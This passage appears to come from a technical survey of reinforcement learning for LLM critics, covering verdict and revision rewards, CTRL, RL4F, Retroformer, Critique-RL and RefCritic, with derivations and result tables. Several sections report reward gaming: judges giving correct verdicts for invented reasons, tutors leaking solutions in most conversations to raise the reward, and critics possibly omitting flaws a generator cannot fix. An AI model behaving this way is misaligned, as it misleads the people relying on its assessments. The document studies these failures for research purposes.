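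Fan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let $D$ be whether the final answer is right, $Y$ the correctness of the steps, $Z$ the critic's written reasoning and $R$ what the critic can tell before it starts writing. If its verdict is wrong with probability $e$, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning carries about the steps. The terms on the right are the critic's initial uncertainty about the answer, the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate, and the uncertainty that would remain if it were told which steps were sound. If these are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (for an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

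This guarantee is weak because the right side of the inequality can never exceed one bit, while identifying one of eight equally likely steps takes three. A critic that wrote only an accurate verdict would satisfy the inequality, since "incorrect" already implies that some step is probably wrong. The ProcessBench scores are much better evidence that the critic learns to locate errors.

The inequality helps explain why the method should struggle when sound steps often lead to failure, or faulty ones to success. In those cases, a correct verdict reveals little about the steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a final-answer label then penalises a critic for pointing out the fault. The quality of the steps is even less closely tied to the outcome in tasks that use tools such as search engines. *AgentProcessBench*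 (2026), a set of such tasks with human step labels, includes a neutral label for exploratory actions that neither help nor harm. On this benchmark, the verdict reward raised the average accuracy of Fan and colleagues' critics at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

In the training step above, five critiques of the file function ended in "incorrect". Suppose two of them identified the `startswith()` bug, while the other three falsely claimed that `abspath()` deletes the file name from the path. All five critiques get the same weight of +0.77, so the update makes the model more likely to report the invented flaw as well as the real one.

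Balanced data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A critic that invents a flaw in every answer will also reject the right answers, so its reward averages only 0.5. But a critic that can detect a wrong answer without identifying the flaw can still get the full reward by attaching any complaint to the verdict. The reward also doesn't increase if the critic mentions the symbolic link after finding the first bug, or suggests a repair. So some methods use the verdict reward only in the first of two stages, and others add a check on the reported flaws.

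Two studies measured how often judges give poor reasons for correct verdicts. In both, the judge compares two answers and explains which is better, so a guess is right half the time. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to a user who froze during a presentation, one sympathetic and the other clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but for its bullet points rather than its sympathy.

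On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation. Training on verdicts alone raised the model's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of mismatched reasons to 46.9%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that share did not rise on this test (45.8% before and 44.6% after). Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched, so some valid reasons missing from the reference explanations may have counted as wrong.

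*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares judges' reasons with people's and finds a similar decline. Verdict-only training reduced the share of human reasons that the judge also gave from 25% to 21% on HelpSteer3, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers think the judge stopped checking carefully because easier cues earned almost the same reward.

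A judge's poor reasons may also do harm when nobody reads them. Lai and colleagues trained the same generator with two judges of almost equal accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave mismatched reasons for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The generator's reward rose steadily under both judges, but its performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The judges differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the poor reasons caused the collapse.

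## Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

With a revision reward, the generator reads the critique and revises its answer, and the critic is rewarded if the revision is correct or better than the original. This encourages useful advice. A verdict reward doesn't, because it depends only on the label at the end of the critique. In most of this work, only the critic is trained and the generator stays fixed. This method needs a way to score the revision, such as unit tests or a reference answer, but nobody has to rate the critique itself.

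### RL4F and Retroformer

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023), an early example of this approach, trained a 770-million-parameter critic to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times as large. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. It was then trained with PPO, receiving a higher reward when GPT-3's revision was closer to a reference answer.

One of the three tasks was putting words in alphabetical order. The reward was $1 - d/n$, where $d$ is the number of words to add, remove or replace to turn the revision into the correct list, and $n$ is the length of the longer list. If the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revision leaves out "mug", the reward is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$.

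| What GPT-3 received before revising | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | 63.7% |
| Critiques from the critic after imitation only | 38.9% |
| Critiques from the critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1% |
| The fixed sentence "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Reference critiques | 75.9% |

After imitation learning alone, the critic made GPT-3's answers much worse. It had trained on errors planted by a program, which did not resemble GPT-3's own mistakes. Reinforcement learning corrected this by training the critic on how its critiques affected GPT-3's answers. But the resulting critic beat the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." by only 0.2 percentage points, or about two lists in a test set of 1,000. Its advantage was clearer over several rounds of critique, which led to up to seven more correct lists. Repeating the fixed sentence corrected no more lists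 and sometimes scrambled correct ones.

The critic did better on plans for everyday tasks such as putting soap in a dishwasher. Revisions scored 22.1 with its critiques and 15.8 with the fixed sentence, on a measure of word overlap with the reference plan. Human-written critiques raised the score to 40.7, an improvement about four times as large as the critic's.

Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, applied the idea to agents that try a task again after failing. A critic with 7 billion parameters reads the record of attempt $i$ and writes advice for the next one. If $G_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, the reward is

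$$r = G_{i+1} - G_i$$

The agent ran on GPT-3 or GPT-4 with little randomness in its output, so Yao and colleagues attribute most of the change in score to the advice.

In one example, the agent was asked for a Teen Titans spinoff series and answered with both the original series and the spinoff. An untrained critic restated the steps that had just failed, while the trained critic pointed the agent to the word "spinoff".

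With GPT-3 as the agent and four retries, replacing an untrained critic with the trained one raised success on household tasks in a text simulation from 84% to 100%. Success rose from 50% to 54% on search questions and only from 35% to 36% on online shopping, with just 100 tasks in each of these two tests. A learned reward model also chose among several critiques at test time, so better critique-writing may not explain all of the gain.

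### The objective and its noise

Let $\pi$ be the critic, $g$ the generator and $y'$ the revision, with $R(y')=1$ if the revision is correct and 0 otherwise. A critique $c$ of answer $y$ to question $x$ leads to a correct revision with probability

$$q(c)=\sum_{y'} g(y'\mid x,y,c)\,R(y')$$

and training maximises the average of $q$ over the critiques that the critic writes:

$$J=\sum_{c}\pi(c\mid x,y)\,q(c)$$

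Only $\pi$ depends on the critic's parameters. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi,\;y'\sim g}\big[R(y')\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

The formula doesn't contain the generator's gradient, so developers can train a critic for a commercial model whose parameters they cannot access.

The reward is only a noisy estimate of $q(c)$, because it depends on whether one revision, or a few, happened to pass. Suppose half of the critiques lead to a passing revision 50% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If the generator revises once after a critique of each kind, the worse critique earns the higher reward 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5), and the two tie half the time.

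The variance of the reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}\big(q(c)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[q(c)\,(1-q(c))\big]$$

The first part comes from real differences between critiques and the second from luck in the revision. In the example they are 0.01 and 0.23, so luck accounts for 96% of the variance. Averaging over $m$ revisions of each critique divides the second part by $m$ but requires $m$ times as many revisions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses such an average, rewarding each critique by the share of its revisions that a judge prefers to the original answer.

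Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, which uses a second network to predict the reward. The predictions were unstable. The researchers think this is because a critique's quality depends on accuracy, completeness and constructiveness together, which makes it hard to trace the reward to particular words. They switched to GRPO, which doesn't need a second network to predict the reward.

### Critiques written with test results in view

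CTRL (critic training via reinforcement learning) begins with a warm start designed for code. The critic and the generator both started as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the training data came from 18,820 competitive programming problems.

1. *Run the program.* The generator writes a program, and a sandbox runs it against the problem's tests.
2. *Turn the result into a hint.* If every test passes, the hint recommends short, positive feedback. If every test fails, it recommends a fresh start. If some fail, it gives an input, the expected output and the actual output. If the program crashes, it gives the error and the code that caused it.
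3. *Write the critique.* The model reads the problem, the program and the hint, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The researchers discard critiques that mention the hint.
4. *Remove the hint.* The critic learns to produce the same critique from the problem and the program alone.

Test results make critiques much better. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, 7.88% of the generator's first programs passed. When the untrained model wrote critiques using the test results, 11.76% passed after revision, and no correct program became incorrect. Giving the raw test results directly to the generator raised the pass rate to only 8.97%, so the critiques helped more than the results alone.

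Fine-tuning did not transfer this benefit to a critic working without test results. Revisions based on the fine-tuned critic's advice fixed 3.52% of all programs but broke 3.03%, for a final pass rate of 8.36%. The untrained critic reached the same rate, with fewer programs fixed and fewer broken. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned critic had learned to write specific, confident advice without the evidence that had made such advice accurate.

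### One update by hand

In the second stage, the critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the reward is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests. Take the file function again, with one test for /safedir_backup and another for a symbolic link that leads outside /safedir. Suppose two of the eight revisions pass both tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the weights, which papers call advantages, are

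$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx-0.58$$

The update raises the probability of the two successful critiques and lowers that of the other six. One of the successful critiques may have described the symbolic-link vulnerability. The other may have been a vague remark about security, after which the generator happened to use `realpath()`. Both get +1.73. A critique that correctly explains the `startswith()` bug gets −0.58 if the generator fixes only that bug.

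As with any GRPO reward, the critic learns nothing from a program if all eight revisions pass or all eight fail. When each critique has a 5% chance of leading to a pass, all eight fail for 66% of programs (0.95⁸). At 25%, all eight fail for only 10%, so a warm start that raises the success rate also gives the critic more programs to learn from in each batch. On hard problems, a single lucky pass has a large effect, because one success among eight gets a weight of +2.65.

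### Results on programming problems

Xie and colleagues tested the finished critic with its training partner, Qwen2.5-Coder, and with GPT-4o, a stronger model that it had never advised. These are the pass rates on CodeContests:

| Critic | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1 round | Qwen2.5-Coder, 5 rounds | GPT-4o, 1 round | GPT-4o, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first programs) | 7.88% | 7.88% | 20.61% | 20.61% |
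| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 9.21% | 20.24% | 19.52% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 12.48% | 20.97% | 20.61% |
| CTRL, warm start only | 8.36% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 16.24% | 23.03% | 25.45% |

After reinforcement learning, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained model had done with them. Compared with the warm start, revision broke fewer programs (0.85% of all programs, down from 3.03%) and fixed more (4.73%, up from 3.52%). The drop in broken programs made up almost two thirds of the improvement. The critic also kept helping over five rounds of revision, although it had trained on single revisions.

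The results were weaker on other tests. On LiveCodeBench, one round with the CTRL critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 32.3% to 33.4%, while critiques from untrained Qwen2.5-Coder raised it to 35.4%. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, the CTRL critic raised Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate from 77.8% to 78.8%. The evidence that a weaker critic can guide a stronger generator therefore comes mainly from CodeContests.

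The generator also rewrote more of its code with the CTRL critic than with self-critique. The average similarity between the old and new programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 with the CTRL critic and 0.48 with self-critique. On LiveCodeBench, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%. A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for efficiency beyond what the time limit requires.

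### Repeated revision

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with a model that has two states, right and wrong. Let $p_t$ be the share of right answers after $t$ rounds, $f$ the chance that a round fixes a wrong answer, and $d$ the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

$$p_{t+1}=(1-d)\,p_t+f\,(1-p_t)$$

Their strong critic has $f=0.3$ and $d=0.1$, so 90% of right answers stay right. From 10% accuracy, one round gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 36%, and a second gives 51.6%. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to a limit, which is the point where repairs and damage balance:

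$$p^{*}=\frac{f}{f+d}=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.1}=75\%$$

The limit depends only on the ratio of $f$ to $d$, so either doubling the chance of a repair to 0.6 or halving the chance of damage to 0.05 raises it to 86%. For the weak critic described earlier, with $f=0.15$ and $d=0.3$, the limit is one third.

The model is too optimistic about long runs. In the first round on CodeContests, the CTRL critic fixed 5.1% of Qwen2.5-Coder's wrong programs and broke 10.8% of the right ones. Using those rates for every round gives the following predictions:

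| Rounds | Predicted pass rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The two-state model assumes that all wrong programs are equally easy to fix. In practice the easy ones are fixed first, and the programs that are still wrong after two rounds are mostly ones that the critic or the generator can't handle. Revisions that break correct programs don't explain the shortfall, because only 0.85% of programs were right at first and wrong after five rounds.

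### Critiques the generator cannot use

A revision reward depends on the generator as well as the critic. If the generator ignores good advice or fails to carry it out, the critic gets no reward.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* separates the critic's contribution from the reviser's on writing tasks. When different models revised the same text using the same critique, the larger models followed the critique more closely and improved the text more. When a larger critic replaced a smaller one and the reviser stayed the same, a judge model rated the critiques higher, but the revisions were only slightly better on average.

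Xie and colleagues saw something similar before training. When a 32-billion-parameter critic could see test results, it raised the pass rate of a generator its own size by half but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter generator by 11%. Judging from these percentages, each generator probably solved only about ten problems initially, so the decline may reflect just one fewer problem solved.

A developer can use this dependence by training the critic with the generator that will use its critiques, so that the critic learns what that generator can act on. But the reward may also teach the critic to leave out true and important flaws that this generator can't fix, even though a human reader would want to know about them. The reward also does little to improve the critic's verdicts, which is why Tang and colleagues add a verdict reward in *RefCritic*.

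### Repairs that would have happened anyway

A generator may correct an error on its second attempt whatever the critique contains. Comparing critiques of the same answer removes some of the credit that critiques get for these corrections. If the generator always corrects the error, all eight critiques get a reward of 1 and their weights are zero. If it corrects the error half the time regardless of the critique, which critiques get positive weights is random, and the effects tend to cancel over many updates. The critic then learns nothing useful, although its average reward is 0.5. A high reward is therefore poor evidence of good critiques unless researchers also measure how well the generator revises without them.

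In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared second attempts made with and without a critique, using agents that shop on a simulated website or carry out simulated science experiments. Late in training, shopping scores rose from the first attempt to the second by 0.23 points without a critique and 7.54 points with one. On the science tasks, the gains were 0.34 and 3.78 points.

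These differences are much larger than in the alphabetization experiment, but the two attempts did not start with equal information. The critic's prompt contained the official scoring criteria and the first attempt's score, and its critiques could pass some of this on. A stricter control would replace the critique with a fixed sentence and the score.

Some rewards are explicitly designed to exclude empty advice. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in images and text. It sends the critic's feedback to a frozen model for revision and treats feedback that leads to no observable improvement as neutral. Another approach is to ask a judge model whether the aspect the critique targeted has improved, which is mainly useful for open-ended writing.

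### Answer leakage

The critic can also earn the full reward by solving the problem itself and including the solution in its critique. This may be acceptable if only the final answer matters. But such a critic can't help with problems it can't solve, and its critique may not explain to a human reader what was wrong. CTRL prompts the critic not to provide direct solutions, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

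Research on tutoring shows how strong the incentive is. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor on conversations with a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B. In half of them the student began with an attempted solution, so the tutor's task was close to a critic's. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{solve}} - \lambda\cdot[\text{a judge rejects the conversation}]$$

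where $r_{\text{solve}}$ is the share of the student's later attempts that are correct. Judge models rejected conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution or was otherwise unhelpful as a teacher.

| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda=0$ (student's success only) | 36.2 | 89.5% |
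| $\lambda=0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. A penalty reduced leakage but also made the student improve less. Developers have to choose $\lambda$ by experiment, and the results don't change smoothly. For instance, leakage was higher with $\lambda=1$ than with $\lambda=0.75$.

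Some of the same researchers later tried to remove the incentive by changing the test. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) had the student solve a new variant of the problem with the tutor's words hidden, so that only the student's own notes could help. The tutor also received a fixed penalty if it made a false statement or handed over the solution, however well the student did.

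The new test alone did not discourage the tutor from leaking solutions. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained without the gates gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with them. The student's gain was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25 on a normalized scale), apparently because the student did as well after copying a solution as after working one out. Leaking no longer increased the reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training did not push the tutor to stop. These figures come from one training run per version.

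Leakage rates from different studies are not comparable. The 2025 study found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked in 29% of conversations before training, while Macina and colleagues measured 93% for the same model. Their judge also counted it as a leak when the tutor left only trivial work. By this standard, their earlier tutor, which was trained with a penalty, still leaked in 83% of conversations.

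The gates would be easier to adapt to critics than the new test, because a critic is supposed to improve the current answer, not a later one. A simple filter takes even less compute. One variant in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) deletes any reported error whose feedback contains the reference answer, unless the student's solution already contained it. Like other rule-based filters, it can miss a derivation that stops one line short of the answer. The boundary between giving feedback and giving away the answer is harder to define in code. For example, recommending `commonpath()` for the file function supplies much of the repair, but a good reviewer would also recommend it.

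### Larger rewards for the last few points

Revisions don't always simply pass or fail. In the shopping simulation, an agent gets partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements. Li and colleagues argue that an improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 is harder to achieve than one from 0.1 to 0.15 and should earn more. Their method, ECHO, gives a critique that takes the score from $s_0$ to $s_1$ the reward

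$$r=\ln\!\left(\frac{1-s_0+\eta}{1-s_1+\eta}\right),\qquad \eta=0.1$$

The first improvement gets a reward of 0.29 and the second 0.05, although a plain difference would give both 0.05. The penalty for a decline is as large as the reward for the matching improvement, and splitting an improvement into two steps doesn't change the total reward.

GRPO cancels much of this because it removes any shift or change of scale in a group's rewards. All the critiques in a group concern the same first attempt, so $s_0$ only shifts their rewards. The formula therefore affects training only through the relative spacing of rewards within a group. If three revisions score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, plain scores give weights of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, while ECHO's formula gives −1.11, −0.21 and +1.32. The perfect revision gets slightly more weight, and the middle one goes from neutral to slightly negative. If every revision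 scores either 0 or 1, the formula gives the same weights as plain scores.

Replacing the formula with the plain difference still lowered the score of an agent based on Qwen3-4B from 90.0 to 86.7 on shopping and from 82.9 to 78.6 on science tasks. Li and colleagues report a larger effect on shopping, which they attribute to the agent's scores there being closer to the maximum. Their figures show this larger effect for a second agent with 7 billion parameters, but the Qwen3-4B agent lost more on the science tasks.

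### Retraining the critic as the generator changes

If the generator is also learning, its mistakes change, and a critic trained on the old mistakes may become less useful. ECHO therefore updates both models at every step. The agent attempts a task, the critic writes eight critiques of the attempt, and the agent tries again after each one. ECHO trains the agent on the scores of the new attempts and the critic on rewards calculated from those scores. *ExecuCritic* similarly trains its critic on the programs its coding model currently writes.

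| Training of the Qwen3-4B agent | Shopping | Household tasks | Science tasks | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| With a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| With a critic that keeps learning (ECHO) | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

The agent did worse on household and science tasks with the frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too much on advice that was redundant or off target. But their frozen critic seems to have had no critic training, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of keeping a critic up to date from the benefit of training one. Freezing a critic halfway through training would be a more direct test.

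By other measures, the critiques did change as the agent changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 62% of the shopping critiques from early in training as general guidance and 13% as precise descriptions of an error. For critiques from the late phase, the shares were 9% and 42%. The agent also became better at using the advice, resolving the issue a critique raised in 75% of cases early on and 95% later. Training took 11% to 25% longer than ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly because the agent had longer text to process when it tried again.

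## Combining verdict and revision rewards

Training a critic with a revision reward helps it give useful advice but does little to make its verdicts more accurate. Xi and colleagues investigated why and then built Critique-RL, which first rewards correct verdicts and later adds the revision reward.

### Three rewards for the same revision

They started with GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and used Qwen2.5-3B as both generator and critic. They fine-tuned the generator to solve problems and follow critiques, then froze it. After a warm start, the critic trained on one of three rewards:

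| Original answer → revision | Final correctness | Change in correctness | Extra pay for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards look different but train the critic in the same way. Let $s$ be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s'_i$ be the same for the revision after critique $i$. The first reward is $s'_i$ and the second is $s'_i - s$. If the baseline is the mean reward over $n$ critiques of the same answer, the advantage under the second reward is

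$$A_i=(s'_i-s)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s'_j-s)=s'_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s'_j$$

which is also the advantage under the first. Even without a baseline, the two gradients are equal on average. The critic has no influence on the original answer, so $s$ is a constant, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi}\big[s\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x,y)\big]=s\,\nabla\sum_c\pi(c\mid x,y)=0$$

The third reward equals the first on wrong answers but is only a fifth as large on right answers, so it penalizes the critic much less for turning a right answer wrong. Suppose three of four critiques leave a right answer intact and the fourth leads the generator to change it to a wrong one. The first two rewards each give an advantage of +0.25 to the three critiques and −0.75 to the fourth, while the third reward gives +0.05 and −0.15.

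GRPO would also remove this difference, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. All three rewards would give weights of +0.58 and −1.73. Critique-RL uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other critiques from each critique's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the third reward can have a different effect.

### Too cautious or too eager

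With either of the first two rewards, revisions broke fewer right answers but fixed only slightly more wrong ones. Xi and colleagues call this critic conservative because it encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone. The third reward produced an aggressive critic. Revisions fixed more wrong answers but broke right ones almost as often as before. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

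They suspect that the rewards neglect judgement because they depend only on the generator's answers. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the critic can tell that an answer has probability $p$ of being right. If the critic objects, the generator fixes a wrong answer with probability $f$ and breaks a right one with probability $d$. If the critic approves, nothing changes. Objecting then increases the expected first reward only if $(1-p)f > pd$, or

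$$p<\frac{f}{f+d}$$

With $f=0.15$ and $d=0.3$, the critic should object only when $p$ is below 33%, so it should approve many answers that are probably wrong. The third reward multiplies $d$ by 0.2, which raises the threshold to 71%, so the critic should object to many answers that are probably right. A verdict reward puts the threshold at 50%.

The direction of the bias depends on the generator. With $f=0.3$ and $d=0.1$, even the first reward has a threshold of 75% and favours an eager critic. A revision reward also gives the critic no reason to reject a wrong answer that the generator can't fix, since the reward is zero whether or not the critic rejects it.

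### Verdicts first, then revisions

Critique-RL's first stage uses only the verdict reward, $r_v$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r_v]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the critic after the warm start. The second stage adds the revision reward $r_{\text{rev}}$, which is 1 if the revision is correct:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{rev}}+\beta_1 r_v]-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi)$$

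Here $\pi_1$ is the critic at the end of the first stage. The verdict term and the KL penalty both help the critic keep what it learned in that stage. In the calculation above, the verdict term changes the threshold to $(f+\beta_1)/(f+d+2\beta_1)$. With $f=0.15$ and $d=0.3$, the threshold rises from 33% to 41% for $\beta_1=0.2$ and to 47% for $\beta_1=0.9$.

The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, which imply quite different priorities. With either value, a critique that approves a wrong answer earns 1 if the generator happens to fix it, while a critique that rejects the answer earns only 0.2 or 0.9 if the revision fails. The paper's sensitivity test covers only values from 0.88 to 0.92, so it can't show how much the choice between 0.2 and 0.9 matters.

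Xi and colleagues compared Critique-RL with their own reruns of Retroformer and CTRL, which used only revision rewards and started from the same warm-started critic. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy after revision if an oracle supplies the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | – | – |
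| Supervised only | 51.84% | 67.59% | 55.7% |
| Retroformer | 52.34% | 68.03% | 55.6% |
| CTRL | 53.86% | 71.42% | 57.6% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 85.20% | 63.1% |

Critique-RL leads CTRL by 4.5 percentage points without the oracle and 5.5 with it, so its advice must be better too. GPT-4o, given reference solutions, also checked 600 Critique-RL critiques that had led the model to fix a wrong answer. It judged 96.2% of the verdicts correct and 93.3% of the critiques high-quality, so few of these fixes seem to have been luck.

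Critique-RL's lead over CTRL was larger on GSM8K, at 87.72% against 81.35%, but smaller on some other tests. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the 7B generator scored 63.39% without a critic, 64.96% with CTRL and 65.75% with Critique-RL. Critique-RL's lead over CTRL there was two questions out of 254. With critiques from the 7B Critique-RL model, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 79.4% with CTRL.

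### What each stage contributes

The ablations used Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| No first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| No second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage without the verdict term and KL penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
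| Second stage with the change in correctness as revision reward | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Second stage with extra pay for corrections | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

The full method and the version that rewards the change in correctness should be equivalent on average, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of the noise. On AQuA, that gap is 2.8 points, or seven questions, which is almost as large as the largest difference in that column. The MATH results are more informative because the gap there is only 0.4 points.

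On MATH, the first stage raised verdict accuracy by 12.2 points over the supervised critic but raised accuracy after revision by only 1.7. The critic then judged answers much better than the CTRL rerun, which had a verdict accuracy of 69.3%, but accuracy after revision was no better (45.9% against 46.1%). The second stage raised accuracy after revision by another 2.7 points and verdict accuracy by 4.1, so the two rewards did not conflict once the verdict term was in place.

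Most of the benefit seems to come from including the verdict term at all. Without the first stage, the critic still reached 47.6%. Adding that stage raised the result by one point, but it also doubled the length of training from 500 to 1,000 steps. Longer training probably helps on its own, since running both stages a second time raised accuracy after revision to 51.0% and verdict accuracy to 86.5%.

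### Unfamiliar problems

The tendency to approve wrong answers was much stronger on problems unlike the training data. One test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to answer questions from TheoremQA, which covers maths, physics, engineering and finance. Only 21.6% of the first answers were right, so a critic that approved everything would have the same verdict accuracy. The critic from the CTRL rerun scored 21.3%, and the Critique-RL critic scored 51.1%.

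Accuracy after revision differed far less, at 29.0% with CTRL and 30.4% with Critique-RL. Most of the improvement over 21.6% therefore occurred even with CTRL's critic, whose verdicts were no better than approving every answer. The generator may simply have benefited from a second attempt.

On AIME25, another generator got 6.67% of its first answers right. The supervised critic's verdict accuracy was also 6.67%, the score it would get by approving every answer. Critique-RL raised verdict accuracy to 30.1%, but the critic still rejected fewer than a third of the wrong answers. Rejecting every answer would have scored 93%. After revision, the generator's accuracy was 7.5% with the supervised critic and 8.5% with Critique-RL.

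### Rewarding advice only after a correct verdict

In *RefCritic*, Tang and colleagues make the revision reward conditional on the verdict. If $v$ is the critic's verdict and $z$ the true label, the total reward is

$$r=\mathbb{1}[v=z]+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[v=z=\text{incorrect}]\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s'_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of revisions the generator writes after each critique. If a critique rejects the faulty file function and three of eight revisions pass the tests, it earns 1.375 with $\lambda=1$. A critique that rejects the function but leads to no successful revision earns 1, and one that approves it earns 0 even if the generator happens to fix the bug. This removes some of the credit for luck that remains in Critique-RL. But a critique that rejects the function because of an invented flaw still earns at least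 1.

The revision reward takes a lot of compute. The critic writes eight critiques of each answer and the generator writes eight revisions for each critique, so each answer needs 64 revisions. The researchers therefore trained for 600 steps with $\lambda=0$, which needs no revisions, and then for 300 steps with $\lambda=1$. They used about 120,000 maths problems and kept at most one right and one wrong answer to each.

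In the tests, the generator revised only the answers that the critic rejected. The table shows accuracy after revision:

| | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B** (first answers) | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised critic | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward, 600 steps | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then verdict reward alone again | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |
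| **R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** (first answers) | 49.1% | 67.6% | 77.7% |
| Supervised critic | 51.3% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Verdict reward, 600 steps | 55.1% | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| Then both rewards | 56.3% | 72.8% | 80.3% |

Training on verdicts alone improved revisions here, although distillation had raised verdict accuracy without improving revisions. This is probably in part because the critic also learned to reason at greater length. The Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during reinforcement learning. Its F1 for finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench was 68.0, up from 49.7 for the original model, even though no reward depended on individual steps.

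The second stage raised the Qwen critic's AIME25 result by 2.7 points. When Tang and colleagues continued training with the verdict reward alone, the result rose by 1.1 points, so the revision reward accounts for the other 1.6. On AIME24, the revision reward accounts for 1.3 points of the 3.9-point gain. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, but the results on OlympiadBench, a much larger set, are similar.

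The order of training also mattered. Using both rewards from the beginning gave 19.5% on AIME25, below the 21.2% for the staged version.

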